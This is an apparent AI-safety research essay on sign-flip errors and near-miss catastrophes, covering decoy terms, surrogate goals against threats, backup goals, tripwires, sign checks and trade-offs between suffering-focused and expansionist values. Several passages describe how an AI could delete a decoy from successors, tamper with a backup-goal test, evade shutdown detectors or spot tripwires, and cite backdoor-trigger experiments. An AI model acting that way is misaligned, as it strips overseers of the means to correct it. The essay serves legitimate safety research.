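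Yudkowsky's wording is compatible with this distinction, since he worries that an error involving the single label might identify V "in a goal-valent way", meaning in a form that works as a goal. On this reading, an AI can know about suffering and still be far from a hyperexistential catastrophe, as long as turning that knowledge into a goal would take several separate errors.

Some goals fail this test even though they never mention suffering. If an AI's goal is to do whatever people would most approve of, it has to use its model of people to score every outcome. If that goal is reversed, the AI will look for whatever they would disapprove of most. The better it understands people, the closer it comes to maximising −V. Separation in motivation would therefore rule out, at least for early systems, a large family of proposals in which an AI serves people by working out what they want.

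Rules about actions keep an AI design further from worse-than-extinction outcomes than goals about the future do. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motives will make it safe largely by leading it to reject opportunities to go rogue, and much less by making it want the same long-term future as people do. These motives need not resemble human ones. Claude's constitution contains a few absolute bans, including one on helping with biological weapons. If an error reversed that ban, the model might help someone kill a great many people, perhaps everyone. But the ban does not rank possible futures, so reversing it would not make the model seek the worst one. An AI governed mainly by such bans would still be close to a design that causes extinction, but far from one that causes anything worse. Azar reports that the new constitution moves away from rigid rules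 and towards reasoning from principles.

It is much less clear whether this kind of separation can last in a language model, because training adjusts the same parameters for both goals and knowledge. The "toxic persona" in GPT-4o appears to be part of how the model recognises morally questionable characters, and turning it up made the model act like one. In that case, the strength of a single signal separated knowing about villains from behaving like one. The model acted like a villain and did not try to minimise V, so the experiment is better evidence that a small change can make a model cruel than that one can give it the goal −V.

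Researchers could measure this distance more directly by training two copies of the same model, one mainly on bans and the other mainly on a description of good values, and counting how many harmful examples it takes before each begins to choose suffering for its own sake. If the model trained on bans needed many more examples, developers would have a practical way to keep a model's motivations some distance from seeking suffering. If both needed the same number, the distance would probably depend on the human text they had both learned from, and rewriting the constitution would do little to increase it.

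## Decoy terms, backup goals and other fail-safe designs

Under the separation principle, developers keep an AI from ranking the worst outcomes. If developers decide that their AI needs the full ranking V to do its job, they would want a design that limits the damage when something goes wrong. One option is to put something harmless at the very bottom of the ranking.

### A decoy at the bottom of the scale

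Yudkowsky considers an AI with the goal U = V + W, where W is a decoy term. In his example, W makes the existence of a piece of paper with a particular meaningless string of characters on it the worst possible event. If an error flips the sign of U, the AI covers the universe in these pieces of paper, which is no worse than covering it in paperclips.

Whether a reversed AI pursues the decoy depends on how much a unit of resources can lower W compared with V. Suppose the AI can use each unit either for torment, which lowers V by a, or for paper, which lowers W by b. It makes only paper if b is greater than a, and only torment if b is smaller. A huge one-off penalty doesn't work, because if the first sheet lowers W by 1,000,000 and later sheets don't lower it at all, the AI makes one sheet and uses everything else for torment. The condition also has to hold for each kind of resource. If b is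 greater than a for matter but smaller for computing power, the AI will use its matter for paper and its computing power for torment.

Even a strong decoy covers only some errors. In this table a is 100, b is 1,000, and all scores are per unit of resources:

| Error | What the AI maximises | Flourishing | Paperclips | Torment | Decoy paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | V + W | **100** | 0 | −100 | −1,000 |
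| All of U flips | −V − W | −100 | 0 | 100 | **1,000** |
| Only V flips | −V + W | −100 | 0 | **100** | −1,000 |
| W is lost, then V flips | −V | −100 | 0 | **100** | 0 |
| Only W flips | V − W | 100 | 0 | −100 | **1,000** |

The decoy helps only when all of U flips. OpenAI's bug was closer to the case where only V flips, because it effectively reversed the reward but not the penalty. The last row shows a danger that the decoy itself creates, in which an AI with a correct V would kill everyone to make paper. An AI like the one in Tomasik's MisconfiguredMinds, which has the right sign but the wrong idea of a happy mind, would ignore the decoy.

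Yudkowsky's decoy is a thought experiment, since today's language models have no written goal to add it to.

### Why the AI would remove it

Yudkowsky thinks the simple version would fail. A working AI with the goal U doesn't want anyone to ever make the paper, and it can see that anyone would make it only because U ranks it last. The AI would therefore leave W out of any successor it built.

With the scores in the table, deleting W raises the present AI's expected score by 900p, where p is the chance that a successor's goals flip. If the successor still has W, a flip leads to paper, which the present AI scores at −1,000. Without W, a flip leads to torment, which the present AI scores at only −100. The problem comes from the condition that makes the decoy work. If b is greater than a, the AI prefers torment to paper, and it would act on that preference even when nothing had gone wrong.

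Yudkowsky suggests a patch in which W penalizes an event that nobody cares about but that would happen on its own at least once in the history of the universe. Deleting W would not stop the event, so the AI would have a reason to keep W and go on preventing it. This would take effort, so designers would have to set the weight of W low enough that the AI did not neglect V.

In the example, the patch works if the AI would lose more from the natural events than 900p plus the effort of preventing them. If p is 1 in 30,000, 900p is 0.03, compared with 100 for a flourishing future, so the patch could reduce the future's value by as little as a few hundredths of a percent. If p is 1 in 100, the AI would have to lose more than 9 from the events. The AI might also find a third option, such as giving its successor a fixed rule against the event without ranking it last.

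Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, doesn't think Yudkowsky's objection is insurmountable. He suggests that the AI could value keeping its goals as they are, but admits that it is unclear how to build this in and that a complete ban on changing goals might block changes its makers would want. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an AI might also rewrite its goals to bargain better or to resist blackmail. Such an AI could keep a decoy for as long as it was useful in negotiations and then drop it, whatever its makers had intended.

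Baumann also mentions a utility function from the researcher Stuart Armstrong that needs no decoy. The function, U, is 1 for an excellent outcome B1, −1 for another excellent outcome B2, and 0 for everything else. The AI brings about B1 if it works as intended and B2 if the sign of U flips. But U treats all other outcomes as equal, so the AI would prefer a 51% chance of B1 and a 49% chance of endless torment to a 50% chance of B1 and a 50% chance of comfortable life on Earth. Its makers would also have to describe two excellent futures correctly, and describing even one is among the hardest parts of alignment.

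### Threats against an AI that works

An AI with exactly the right values can also help bring about the worst outcomes if it responds badly to threats. An AI that cares about V will give up a lot to prevent whatever is worst according to V, so anyone who wants its resources has a reason to threaten to cause it. Baumann imagines an AI that controls a great deal of money and has learned what people want. A rival AI could demand some of the money and threaten to kill people if the first AI refuses. A paperclip maximiser would not care about such a threat, so nobody would have a reason to make one.

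Most of the harm comes from threats that fail. Suppose giving in costs 10 and the threatened act would do 1,000 of harm. If the AI gives in 90% of the time and the threatener always follows through on a refusal, the expected loss is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 109

and 100 of that comes from the threats that someone carries out.

A surrogate goal is a decoy that draws threats away from what an agent values most. In Baumann's example, Alice wants above all to stay alive. She gives herself the additional goal of preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob would have threatened to kill her unless she paid him, but now he threatens to make the sphere. If she refuses and he makes it, nobody gets hurt. She still pays as often as before, but the expected loss in the numerical example falls from 109 to 9.

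According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea at the Center in unpublished work in 2016, Baumann named it in 2017, and Yudkowsky independently had a similar idea.

Baumann also offers surrogate goals as protection against sign flips, but this use calls for a slightly different weight than protection against threats. To keep its bargaining position unchanged, an AI should care about the surrogate as much as the real harm. A sign-flipped AI would then have no preference between the two. A little extra weight on the surrogate would make the flipped AI prefer it, but would also make the working AI a slightly better target for threats.

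Baumann notes that an AI could get the same protection from threats without changing its goals if it followed updateless decision theory, under which an agent chooses the best overall policy instead of the best action at each moment. It would take threats about the sphere seriously because that policy serves V. The AI would have no W to delete, but it would also have no protection against a sign flip, since a reversed AI would choose whatever policy served −V.

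### What makes a surrogate goal work

Bob chooses his threat based on what he believes Alice cares about. If he thinks she is bluffing about the sphere, he will threaten her life, and she will be no better off than before. Once she has changed her goals, she also has a reason to hide the change, because publicizing it invites threats about spheres. It is therefore easier for her to announce the new goal before adopting it.

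Her behaviour won't convince him either. As Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, people infer others' values mainly from their actions, and a good surrogate goal barely changes Alice's. She could prove that she cares by wasting some money on preventing spheres. An AI might avoid this expense if its makers gave it the surrogate goal from the start and let others inspect its goals.

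Baumann also wants a surrogate goal to make threatening Alice neither more nor less profitable. If it made threats less profitable, threateners might punish people for adopting such goals, and they would aim the punishment at the original goal. If it made threats more profitable, Alice would lose more money to threateners.

This balance is hard to strike when the threatener knows things that Alice doesn't, a problem that Baumann (2019) models in *Surrogate goals and private information*. Suppose Alice believes that carrying out a threat against either her life or her surrogate goal would cost Bob $100, but he has found a way to kill her for $90. He will then threaten her life. She could deflect him by choosing a surrogate that would cost only $80 to attack, but that would make her a cheaper target for everyone else. If both sides knew all the costs, the surrogate would only need to be a cent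 cheaper.

Surrogate goals are harder to use when more people are involved. If Alice's relatives also want her to live, a death threat puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat about her sphere affects only her, so Bob may prefer the death threat. The family could agree on a shared surrogate goal, but each member might do better by choosing a different one.

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves every side better off, whatever their original strategies. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, considers these changes unusually robust because they make conflict less harmful without shifting bargaining power or requiring the sides to agree on what is fair. He warns that AIs, or the people supervising them, may still fail to adopt these changes, for example by committing too early to strategies that rule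 them out.

### Surrogate goals in language models

In April 2026, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues published the first known experiment with surrogate goals, *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. They tried to make language models treat a threat to burn money like an ordinary threat. In one of their 101 scenarios, a dishonest company threatens to spend money on spreading damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The method succeeds if the model gives in to the second threat as often as it originally gave in to the first.

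The researchers first had to adjust the models' normal behaviour. Some models seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made the test trivial. Others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones, so the researchers told them not to. (One such threat was to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.)

They compared four methods. The simplest was a written instruction, and the second was fine-tuning. The third split the job into three prompts. The first asks the model whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat, here a threat to burn money. The second asks it to translate that threat into the ordinary one, and the third asks it to respond to the translation. The model doesn't see the surrogate threat in the last step, so it can't reason that nobody would get hurt. The fourth method added fine-tuning for the translation step.

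Fine-tuning matched the models' original responses best. The three-step method was close behind, and the simple instruction was far worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, where money might burn for reasons unrelated to a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. It also had little or no effect on general ability, whereas the simple instruction made Claude 3 Opus much worse at some tests, mostly because the model refused more often.

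These models date from 2023 and 2024, and they only had to choose between giving in and refusing. A real target of a threat might call the police or run its own advertising campaign, and it is less clear how to translate such responses. The experiment also did not test credibility, since no second agent had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal. The three-step method puts the goal in the program around the model, so a threatener would have to inspect that program and trust its owner not to change it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) still describes its research on safe Pareto improvements as conceptual.

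### Backup goals and their triggers

Decoys and surrogates leave the AI's main goal in charge, but a backup goal, which is simpler and less ambitious, takes over if the main goal fails certain safety criteria. Backup goals are one example of the "graceful fails" that Gloor proposed in his 2016 paper, which are designs that make a failure less terrible without making it less likely. He thought such designs would be easiest to introduce against near misses, because the researchers involved would already be worried about the risks.

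It is difficult to choose when the backup should take over. Suppose the main goal works 90% of the time, and a good future is worth 100, a future under the backup goal 20 and a failure −50. Without a backup, the expected value is 85. A trigger that catches 90% of failures and misfires in 5% of the cases where the main goal works raises this to 87.7. If it misfires in 10% of those cases, the expected value is 84.1, which is worse than having no backup. But if a failure is worth −1,000, even the worse trigger raises the expected value from −10 to 74.6.

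The trigger also needs a test that doesn't repeat the mistake in the main goal. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds would pass any test that used its own definition of happiness. A test for large numbers of new minds would catch it, but would also prevent the future that many expansionists want. Gloor expected this kind of problem, and listed choosing criteria that people with different values could accept as one of the main difficulties.

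*Focus areas of worst-case AI safety*, a post on Baumann's website, summarises Oesterheld's work on a similar idea. He would put both goals into a single utility function, so that the AI pursues the main goal, V, if V passes the test and a more cautious goal if it doesn't. The AI may have less reason to resist the switch because the switch is part of what it wants. It could still have a reason to tamper with the test if it expected to do much better under V.

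The cautious goal might be risk-averse, which would make the AI more willing to compromise with others. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for building in this caution from the start, with no trigger. A risk-averse AI might take a guaranteed $40 over an even chance of $100. If it turned out to have the wrong goals, it might also accept a modest payment instead of attempting a risky rebellion. Risk aversion protects people mainly from an AI that wants power, and less from one that sincerely tries to make happy minds but gets them wrong.

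Neither Gloor's paper nor the post on Baumann's website reports a test of a backup goal. Both also propose safer goals for systems under test, in case one unexpectedly becomes extremely capable. Gloor's "dummy goals" would be easy to program and interesting enough to measure progress, and would lead to a tolerable outcome if the AI took over. Solving abstract puzzles might qualify, but guarding a single paperclip would not, because it would leave the AI with the spare resources that worried Gloor. Dummy goals barely affect the intended future, since no one plans to release the test system, but they limit what developers can learn from a test. The post suggests keeping other minds out of the tests, though an AI that will work with people eventually needs to be tested with them.

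### Second-best behaviour in language models

Researchers have tested something like a backup in language models by training them to do less harm when their main safeguard fails. *Plan B* (Stastny, 2025) describes experiments at the Center on Long-Term Risk with three open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. Stastny first trained each model to refuse harmful requests, such as how to make a bomb, but to give useful answers when a secret trigger appeared. He then gave it safety training without the trigger.

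Ordinary safety training, which rewarded refusals over helpful answers, barely changed what the models did when the trigger appeared. Stastny's version added a second preference, for useless answers over useful ones. After this training, the models still complied when the trigger appeared, but most of the information they gave was much less useful. They kept their general abilities but became somewhat less likely to refuse harmful requests overall, so he wanted more testing before any company used the method.

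In *Training with Honeypots*, Pandey, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a similar preference to defend three open models against users who try to bypass their safeguards, rewarding nonsensical answers over workable ones. When asked for help with hate mail, for example, a model might recommend stamps that exist only on Tuesdays. For one of the models, human raters found the answers that got past the safeguards less usable and often nonsensical.

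These experiments show that training can change what a model does after a safeguard fails, even if the safeguard fails just as often. Both deal with dangerous information and don't test whether a model would avoid causing suffering. Stastny wants to see whether similar training could make a misaligned AI less spiteful.

### Redundant safeguards

*Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* also recommends combining many imperfect safeguards. These could include a rule against causing suffering, a separate network that shuts the AI down when it detects suffering, and a requirement to ask people before creating sentient beings. According to the post, this would probably not be enough to align an AI with human values, but it is more promising when the aim is only to avoid the worst outcomes.

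Suppose three detectors each miss 20% of dangerous plans. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same plan 0.8% of the time. If they all use the same definition of suffering, they will miss suffering in the same kinds of minds, and the figure could be close to 20%. False alarms also add up. If each detector wrongly stops 5% of good plans, together they stop about 14%.

The AI may also try to remove anything that gets in its way, so the post favours building safeguards into its goals. But a fixed penalty of 1,000 for causing suffering would not stop an AI that gained 1 from every happy life, once it could create more than 1,000 of them. And an AI whose goals include a measure of suffering could end up maximising suffering if the sign of that measure flipped. A detector that can only switch the AI off avoids the sign-flip problem, but the AI has a reason to evade it.

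The post also proposes tripwires, which are fake opportunities that shut the AI down if it takes them. One might offer it a large gain that would cause enormous suffering, and another a chance to gain power through extortion. A very intelligent AI would probably recognise these traps.

### Checking the sign

Some checks take almost nothing away from the intended future. Before training starts, developers can test the reward model on pairs of answers whose ranking they already know. A reward model that agrees with people 75% of the time should rank about 75 out of 100 pairs correctly, while a reversed one would get about 25 right. The chance that a correct model scores 50 or lower is less than one in a million.

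This test has to use the final number that training increases. OpenAI's reward model was fine, but the refactor flipped its score later in the calculation, so testing the reward model alone would have missed the bug. Comparing the final numbers for one cheerful text and one obscene text would have been enough to catch it.

Reversed labels in the training data are another possible source of error. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes reward models trained on 1,000 pairs in which the harmful answer was marked as the better one. On general questions outside the training data, these models also preferred harmful answers. Language models trained on the same pairs showed a far weaker preference for harm. A general test of the reward model might therefore reveal reversed labels even if developers don't know which data is at fault, while a test of only the finished language model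 could miss them.

Developers could also have two teams write the objective separately and stop training whenever the versions disagree. Repeating the checks after every change to the code or settings would address Anirandis's worry about errors in a finished system. A false alarm would waste a few hours of computing time. None of these measures would catch the mistake in MisconfiguredMinds, where the sign is correct.

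## How much each side gains from avoiding near misses

Checking the sign of an AI's objective takes a few hours, but other safeguards could make the AI less likely to bring about the future people want. For example, a backup goal could take over from a main goal that was working. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) considers astronomical suffering, extinction and the loss of positive value in relation to one another, partly because measures against one may increase another. One way to measure each side's stake in near misses is to ask how much of its chance of success it would give up to avoid them.

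### The price each view would pay

We can give extinction a value of 0, the good future a value of G and the worst near miss a value of −D. We then multiply D by a weight, k, which is 1 for classical utilitarians and higher for people with suffering-focused values.

Suppose a safeguard turns some near misses into extinctions, as a decoy term might. It moves a probability Δ from the near miss to extinction, but also moves a probability c from the good future to extinction. Expected value changes by

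Δ × k × D − c × G

The safeguard is worth having if Δ × k × D is greater than c × G, so the most a view will pay is

c = Δ × k × D / G

For illustration, let G and D both be 1. A safeguard that cuts the risk of the worst near miss from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million has a Δ of 0.0001 − 0.000001 = 0.000099. If the risk starts at 1 in a million and the safeguard again makes it 100 times smaller, Δ is 0.00000099. The trade-offs below are measured in percentage points of the chance of success.

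| Weight on suffering (k) | Highest price, starting risk 1 in 10,000 | Highest price, starting risk 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 0.01 | about 0.0001 |
| 100 | about 1 | about 0.01 |
| 1,000 | about 10 | about 0.1 |

At the higher starting risk, all three views would accept a safeguard that cost 0.005 points. If it cost half a point, the classical utilitarian would refuse it and the other two would still want it. (The LessWrong commenters' guesses about sign flips were roughly 1 in 30,000, which lies between the two starting risks, and under one in a million, which is below both.)

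The hundredth of a percentage point of success that a classical utilitarian would give up for the safeguard is a small share of the future, but if the good future would contain 10^30 happy lives, it is worth 10^26 of them. Other work may still achieve more. Suppose a team can spend a year either on the safeguard or on ordinary alignment research that raises the chance of success by 0.05 points. At the higher starting risk, the research is worth about five times as much as the safeguard if k is 1, but the safeguard is worth about 20 times as much as the research if k is 100. Once the risk is down to 1 in a million, someone with a k of 100 would choose the research too, while someone with a k of 1,000 would keep working on the safeguard.

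In an endnote to *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor writes that every decent person wants to avoid the worst failures of alignment. He adds that once someone has dealt with the obvious ones, people with upside-focused views may find other alignment work more promising, while for downside-focused people nothing matters more than reducing the risk from very small to extremely small.

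#### Views that count only suffering

Someone who counts only suffering places no value on the happiness in the good future. If extinction brings no more suffering than the good future would, this person loses nothing when the good future becomes less likely, and will accept any reduction in its probability to make a near miss less likely.

That condition may not hold when an AI causes the extinction, because an alien AI might still create suffering minds as tools or in simulations. Gloor thinks a compassionate AI would limit this by accepting slightly less efficient robots or running fewer simulations. Let e be the suffering in the paperclip outcome, and suppose the good future contains none. The safeguard then prevents Δ × (D − e) of suffering and causes c × e, so the highest price is

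c = Δ × (D − e) / e

If e is a millionth of D, the formula gives far more than 100 points, so this person would still give up any chance of success. If e is a thousandth of D, they would give up about 10 points, and if e is a hundredth, about 1 point. A strict suffering reducer who expects alien AIs to cause that much suffering would therefore give up no more than someone with a k of 100 who thinks the paperclip outcome is empty.

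### Is the worst future as bad as the best is good?

The table assumes that D equals G. Whether this is reasonable depends partly on whether pain and pleasure can be produced equally efficiently. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman (2012) uses "hedonium" for hypothetical computing hardware that produces as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and "dolorium" for hardware that does the same for pain. If one civilisation used all its energy on dolorium and another used the same amount on hedonium, D/G would be the pain per joule of dolorium divided by the pleasure per joule of hedonium. Shulman expects the two rates to be equal by default.

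In human life, the worst pains seem stronger than the best pleasures. Shulman's evolutionary explanation is that an animal loses far more reproductive success by dying than it gains from a single mating, so the pain of a deadly injury may be more intense than the pleasure of an orgasm. Hedonium does not have to guide an animal's behaviour, so its makers could set pleasure to the maximum. If pleasure and pain depend on processes such as memory and conscious reflection, Shulman thinks they would make similar demands on the hardware.

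Gwern objected in the comments that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, and that it is easy to cause horrific pain by stimulating nerves but hard to cause pleasure. Shulman replied that evolution linked pain to damage because animals can detect damage easily, and that artificial minds need not have the same connections. Gwern then raised the case of a mind that has goals for the outside world and knows what is happening there. Such a mind is satisfied only if the world is in good order, which takes more effort to create than disorder.

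This last objection matters more for expansionists who want friendship and achievement than for those who would be content with hedonium. A life of real achievement needs a working world around it, while torment probably needs much less. For expansionists who want such lives, D could be larger than G even if pleasure and pain take the same resources to produce.

#### Whether the comparison means anything

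In a reply to Shulman, Knutsson (2017) doubts that anyone can yet assess Shulman's claim, because nobody has said what a unit of pleasure or pain is. Knutsson compares it to asking whether a joule of energy could produce more fear or more pride. One philosophical proposal is to use the smallest noticeable difference in pleasure or pain as the unit. But it is unclear what that would mean for a fish, let alone for future hardware, and a machine built to pass through as many of these steps as possible might not seem to be suffering especially badly.

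The break-even formula does not need such units, because its result depends only on the combined ratio k × D / G. To find their own ratio, people can imagine choosing between certain extinction and a gamble that leads to either the good future or the worst near miss. If they would take the gamble only when the chance of the good future is at least q, their ratio is q / (1 − q). Someone who would accept anything better than even odds has a ratio of 1. Someone who would insist on at least 99% has a ratio of 99, whether they think pain matters more or think it takes fewer resources to produce. Knutsson makes the related point that we can't tell from how people trade hedonium against dolorium whether they disagree about ethics or about engineering.

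He also distinguishes efficiency from intensity. The most efficient hardware might produce an enormous amount of mild pleasure, so pain could reach much greater extremes than pleasure even if both were equally efficient. A classical utilitarian cares only about the total, but for people whose main concern is extreme suffering, this possibility would be a reason for a higher k.

Knutsson adds that hardware for producing pain might be easier or take fewer resources to create than hardware for producing pleasure, regardless of the resources each needs to run. This difference would matter less to a superintelligence that worked out one design and copied it across galaxies.

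#### Near misses that fall short of the worst

Few near misses would fill the universe with dolorium. In MisconfiguredMinds, for example, the suffering is only incidental. If it is a thousandth as dense as after a sign flip, D is 0.001, and a safeguard has to reduce the probability of MisconfiguredMinds by 1,000 times as much as that of a sign flip to be equally valuable. Cutting the risk of MisconfiguredMinds from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000 would be worth as much to a classical utilitarian as cutting the risk of the worst near miss from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. Expansionists therefore gain much from preventing these milder failures only if those failures are fairly likely.

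### Where a weight of 100 or 1,000 comes from

The higher weights in the table come from Gloor, who estimates that a view is downside-focused in practice if it gives reducing extreme suffering perhaps 100 or 1,000 times as much weight as creating optimised happiness. At lower weights, he thinks a view's priorities depend on its other details. He warns that such numbers are meaningless unless people say exactly what they are comparing. For the distant future, the relevant comparison is between the best possible happiness and the worst possible suffering, and presumably nobody has experienced either.

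Many people agree that, within the limits of human biology, suffering is much stronger than happiness. Gloor describes two explanations. The first is that evolution selected more strongly against animals giving themselves endless pleasure than against animals torturing themselves. If so, advanced technology could produce happiness that compares much better with suffering. The second is that creating happiness will never be as morally urgent as preventing extreme suffering, however good the happiness becomes.

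How much someone should give up for the safeguard could depend heavily on which explanation is right. Suppose someone has a k of 1,000 because of how human pains and pleasures compare. If the first explanation is correct and their k would fall to 1 once they had experienced both extremes, they should give up 0.01 points for the safeguard instead of 10. Shulman told a commenter who cared more about pain that experiencing both extremes would probably make their view less negative.

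Magnus Vinding rejects this reasoning in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*. Even if the best pleasure and the worst pain were equally intense, he argues, they need not matter equally, because nobody is harmed if a blissful being never exists. He cites Roger Thisdell, a meditator who has experienced many kinds of intense bliss and still denies that pleasure is a positive good. Vinding adds that most people are as unfamiliar with the worst suffering as with the greatest pleasure, so inexperience is not a reason to lower k. Thisdell's report is some evidence against Shulman's prediction, but it comes from one person with a human brain.

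Vinding also thinks suffering may remain more intense than pleasure in a competitive future, because intense suffering is a strong motivator. This would increase the suffering in such a future, but we can infer little from it about the extremes of suffering or pleasure that an AI could produce if it were free to optimise for either.

### Expansionists who think goodness has a limit

Some expansionists would give up far more to avoid near misses than the table suggests, even without giving suffering any extra weight in everyday choices. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) use the same kind of scale, with extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. They put the worst feasible future at −1 if value has no upper or lower limit, but at −10,000 if there is a limit on how good the future can be and none on how bad.

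An upper limit on value is attractive because the alternative has strange implications. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and very happy people living in or near our solar system. Someone who thinks value grows in proportion to resources would give up a guarantee of this future for a 0.001% chance of a near-best one, with extinction otherwise. In their example, an upper limit makes the common-sense utopia worth 0.8, which avoids this trade. A lower limit is harder to defend, because a terrible future could always become twice as bad by becoming larger. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it intuitively plausible that the worst feasible future is much worse than the best is good. In a footnote to *No Easy Eutopia*, they call the opposite view, with a much higher limit on good than on bad, "entirely implausible".

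Someone with a D of 10,000 and a k of 1 would give up 99 points for the first safeguard in the table, ten times as many as someone with a k of 1,000. For them, a 1 in 10,000 chance of the worst future is as bad as a certainty of the best future is good. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that extinction may be better on views like this, though possibly not if aliens would then settle the same region of space and do worse.

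Expansionists who see no upper limit might also give up a lot, depending on what success would bring. On their view, the common-sense utopia is worth only 0.0001 because it leaves nearly all the universe's resources unused. If people would realistically achieve nothing better, G would be 0.0001 and these expansionists would again give up 99 points.

Many people are unsure which of these views is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider someone who gives equal credence to three possibilities: no limits, limits in both directions, and only an upper limit. If the best future is worth 1 on all three views, the worst is worth −1 on the first two and −10,000 on the third. The average is −3,334, so this person would give up 33 points. But Moorhouse and MacAskill find this way of combining the views implausible, because it makes the weight of each view depend on the size of the universe.

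Moorhouse and MacAskill also describe a method that compares the views in pairs. The two views without a lower limit agree about how bad suffering is, and the two with an upper limit agree about how good the best future is. On the resulting scale, the average worst future is only about twice as bad as the average best future is good. The amount the person would give up falls to 0.02 points, even though their credences are the same in both calculations. Moorhouse and MacAskill draw no strong conclusion about how to make such comparisons, so an expansionist who is uncertain about limits has no settled figure for how much to give up.

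### Expansionists with little at stake

A few views that favour a large future give no reason to give up anything to avoid near misses. "Positive utilitarianism", as Tomasik uses the term, holds that happiness matters and suffering doesn't. For a positive utilitarian, a universe of torment is worth the same as an empty one, so D is 0 and they would give up nothing. Someone who gives suffering a hundredth of the weight of happiness would give up at most 0.0001 points at the higher starting risk.

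People who value conscious life above everything else would object to a safeguard that turned near misses into extinctions, even if it had no other drawbacks. If any future with conscious minds is worth 1, even a universe of tormented ones, and extinction is worth 0, the safeguard reduces expected value by Δ, the probability it moves from near misses to extinction. They could still accept a safeguard that replaced torment with another future containing minds.

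A related argument is that a life cannot be bad overall if the being living it wants to continue. On this view, MisconfiguredMinds could be a good future if its depressed creatures preferred to stay alive. Gloor replies that someone could engineer beings that feel only agony but always want to remain conscious. He also thinks the wish to live is poor evidence of well-being, because evolution is unlikely to produce animals that easily decide their lives are not worth living. As a test, he asks how many people would take a pill that removed their conscious experience but changed nothing else about them.

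These exceptions probably don't reduce the shared interest by much. Gloor calls it idiosyncratic to put overriding weight on conscious life, and he presumes that very few people think creating happiness is more important than reducing suffering. He cites no survey for either claim.

### When concern for suffering could backfire

Suffering reducers have a further reason to care about sign flips, because an AI that shares their values could add far more suffering if its goal flipped than it could prevent if it worked. Tomasik supposes that, by default, the future will contain a millionth of the maximum possible suffering. An AI that successfully opposed suffering could remove at most that millionth. If its goal flipped, it would create as much suffering as possible.

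Let the greatest possible amount of suffering be 1, and let p be the chance of a sign flip. Without the concern for suffering, expected suffering is 0.000001. With it, expected suffering is about p, even if the AI removes all suffering whenever it works correctly. The concern therefore increases expected suffering if p is greater than one in a million. If p is 1 in 30,000, expected suffering is about 33 times what it would be without the concern.

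A sign flip is much less dangerous for someone who wants more of something rare. If a paperclip maximiser became a paperclip minimiser, the universe would lose only the few paperclips it would otherwise have had. Happiness is also rare compared with how much there could be, so Tomasik jokes that safety from sign flips may be the only good argument for positive utilitarianism.

Unusual moral concerns could backfire in the same way as concern for suffering. If a campaigner persuades others that insects matter, an AI that learns human values may learn to protect insects. If the AI's goal is then reversed, it has a reason to torment them.

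Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic, and the result depends heavily on his assumption about the default future. If that future would contain a thousandth of all possible suffering and the AI would remove half of it, concern for suffering would backfire only if p were above 1 in 2,000. The calculation also assumes that a flipped AI would be harmless without this concern. Most people already care about suffering, so an AI that learned human values would probably know enough to create suffering after a flip, and a suffering reducer who made the goal more precise might add only a little to the danger.

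Tomasik is unsure whether concern for suffering does more harm than good overall. He suspects it is quite positive among people who might study questions like this one, and that wider public concern helps produce more such people. He is less sure about trying to write concern for suffering explicitly into an AI's goals.

Expansionists have much more to gain from a working AI than from avoiding a flip. If the chance of success is 30%, G and D are both 1 and p is 1 in 30,000, the expected gain from the good future is about 9,000 times the expected loss from a flip, so the risk would hardly affect their decision to build the AI. A safeguard could reverse that decision for a strict suffering reducer who accepts Tomasik's assumptions. If it cut the chance of a flip from 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 3 million, expected suffering would fall from 33 times the default to a third of it.

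## Disagreement over alignment research and costly safeguards

Expansionists need alignment research to succeed, because only an AI with the right goals will build the future they want. Suffering reducers have more reason to hesitate, because although the research could prevent a great deal of suffering, it could also turn AIs that would have ignored minds into AIs that create them and get them slightly wrong. The two groups may also disagree about how much the first powerful AIs should attempt and what should happen if one fails.

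### Tomasik's curve

In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik compares near-miss risk to the Laffer curve from economics. A tax rate of 0% raises no money, and neither does a rate of 100% if people stop earning, so revenue peaks somewhere in between. Near-miss risk is similarly low with no alignment research, because the AI ends up like a paperclip maximiser, too far from human values to miss them narrowly, and with perfect research, because the AI has exactly the right values. The risk peaks somewhere between the two, so whether a little more research raises or lowers it depends on which side of the peak the world is on.

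A small model reproduces the curve. Let b be the chance that an AI's goals concern human values at all, and t the chance that those goals are right if they do. The chance of a near miss is b × (1 − t). The table uses invented numbers and counts an alien future as 1 unit of suffering and an aligned one as 0.

| Alignment research | b | t | Aligned | Near miss | Alien | Expected suffering if near misses average 1 unit | Expected suffering if they average 3 units |
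|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A little | 20% | 10% | 2% | 18% | 80% | 0.98 | 1.34 |
| A moderate amount | 60% | 30% | 18% | 42% | 40% | 0.82 | 1.66 |
| A great deal | 90% | 80% | 72% | 18% | 10% | 0.28 | 0.64 |
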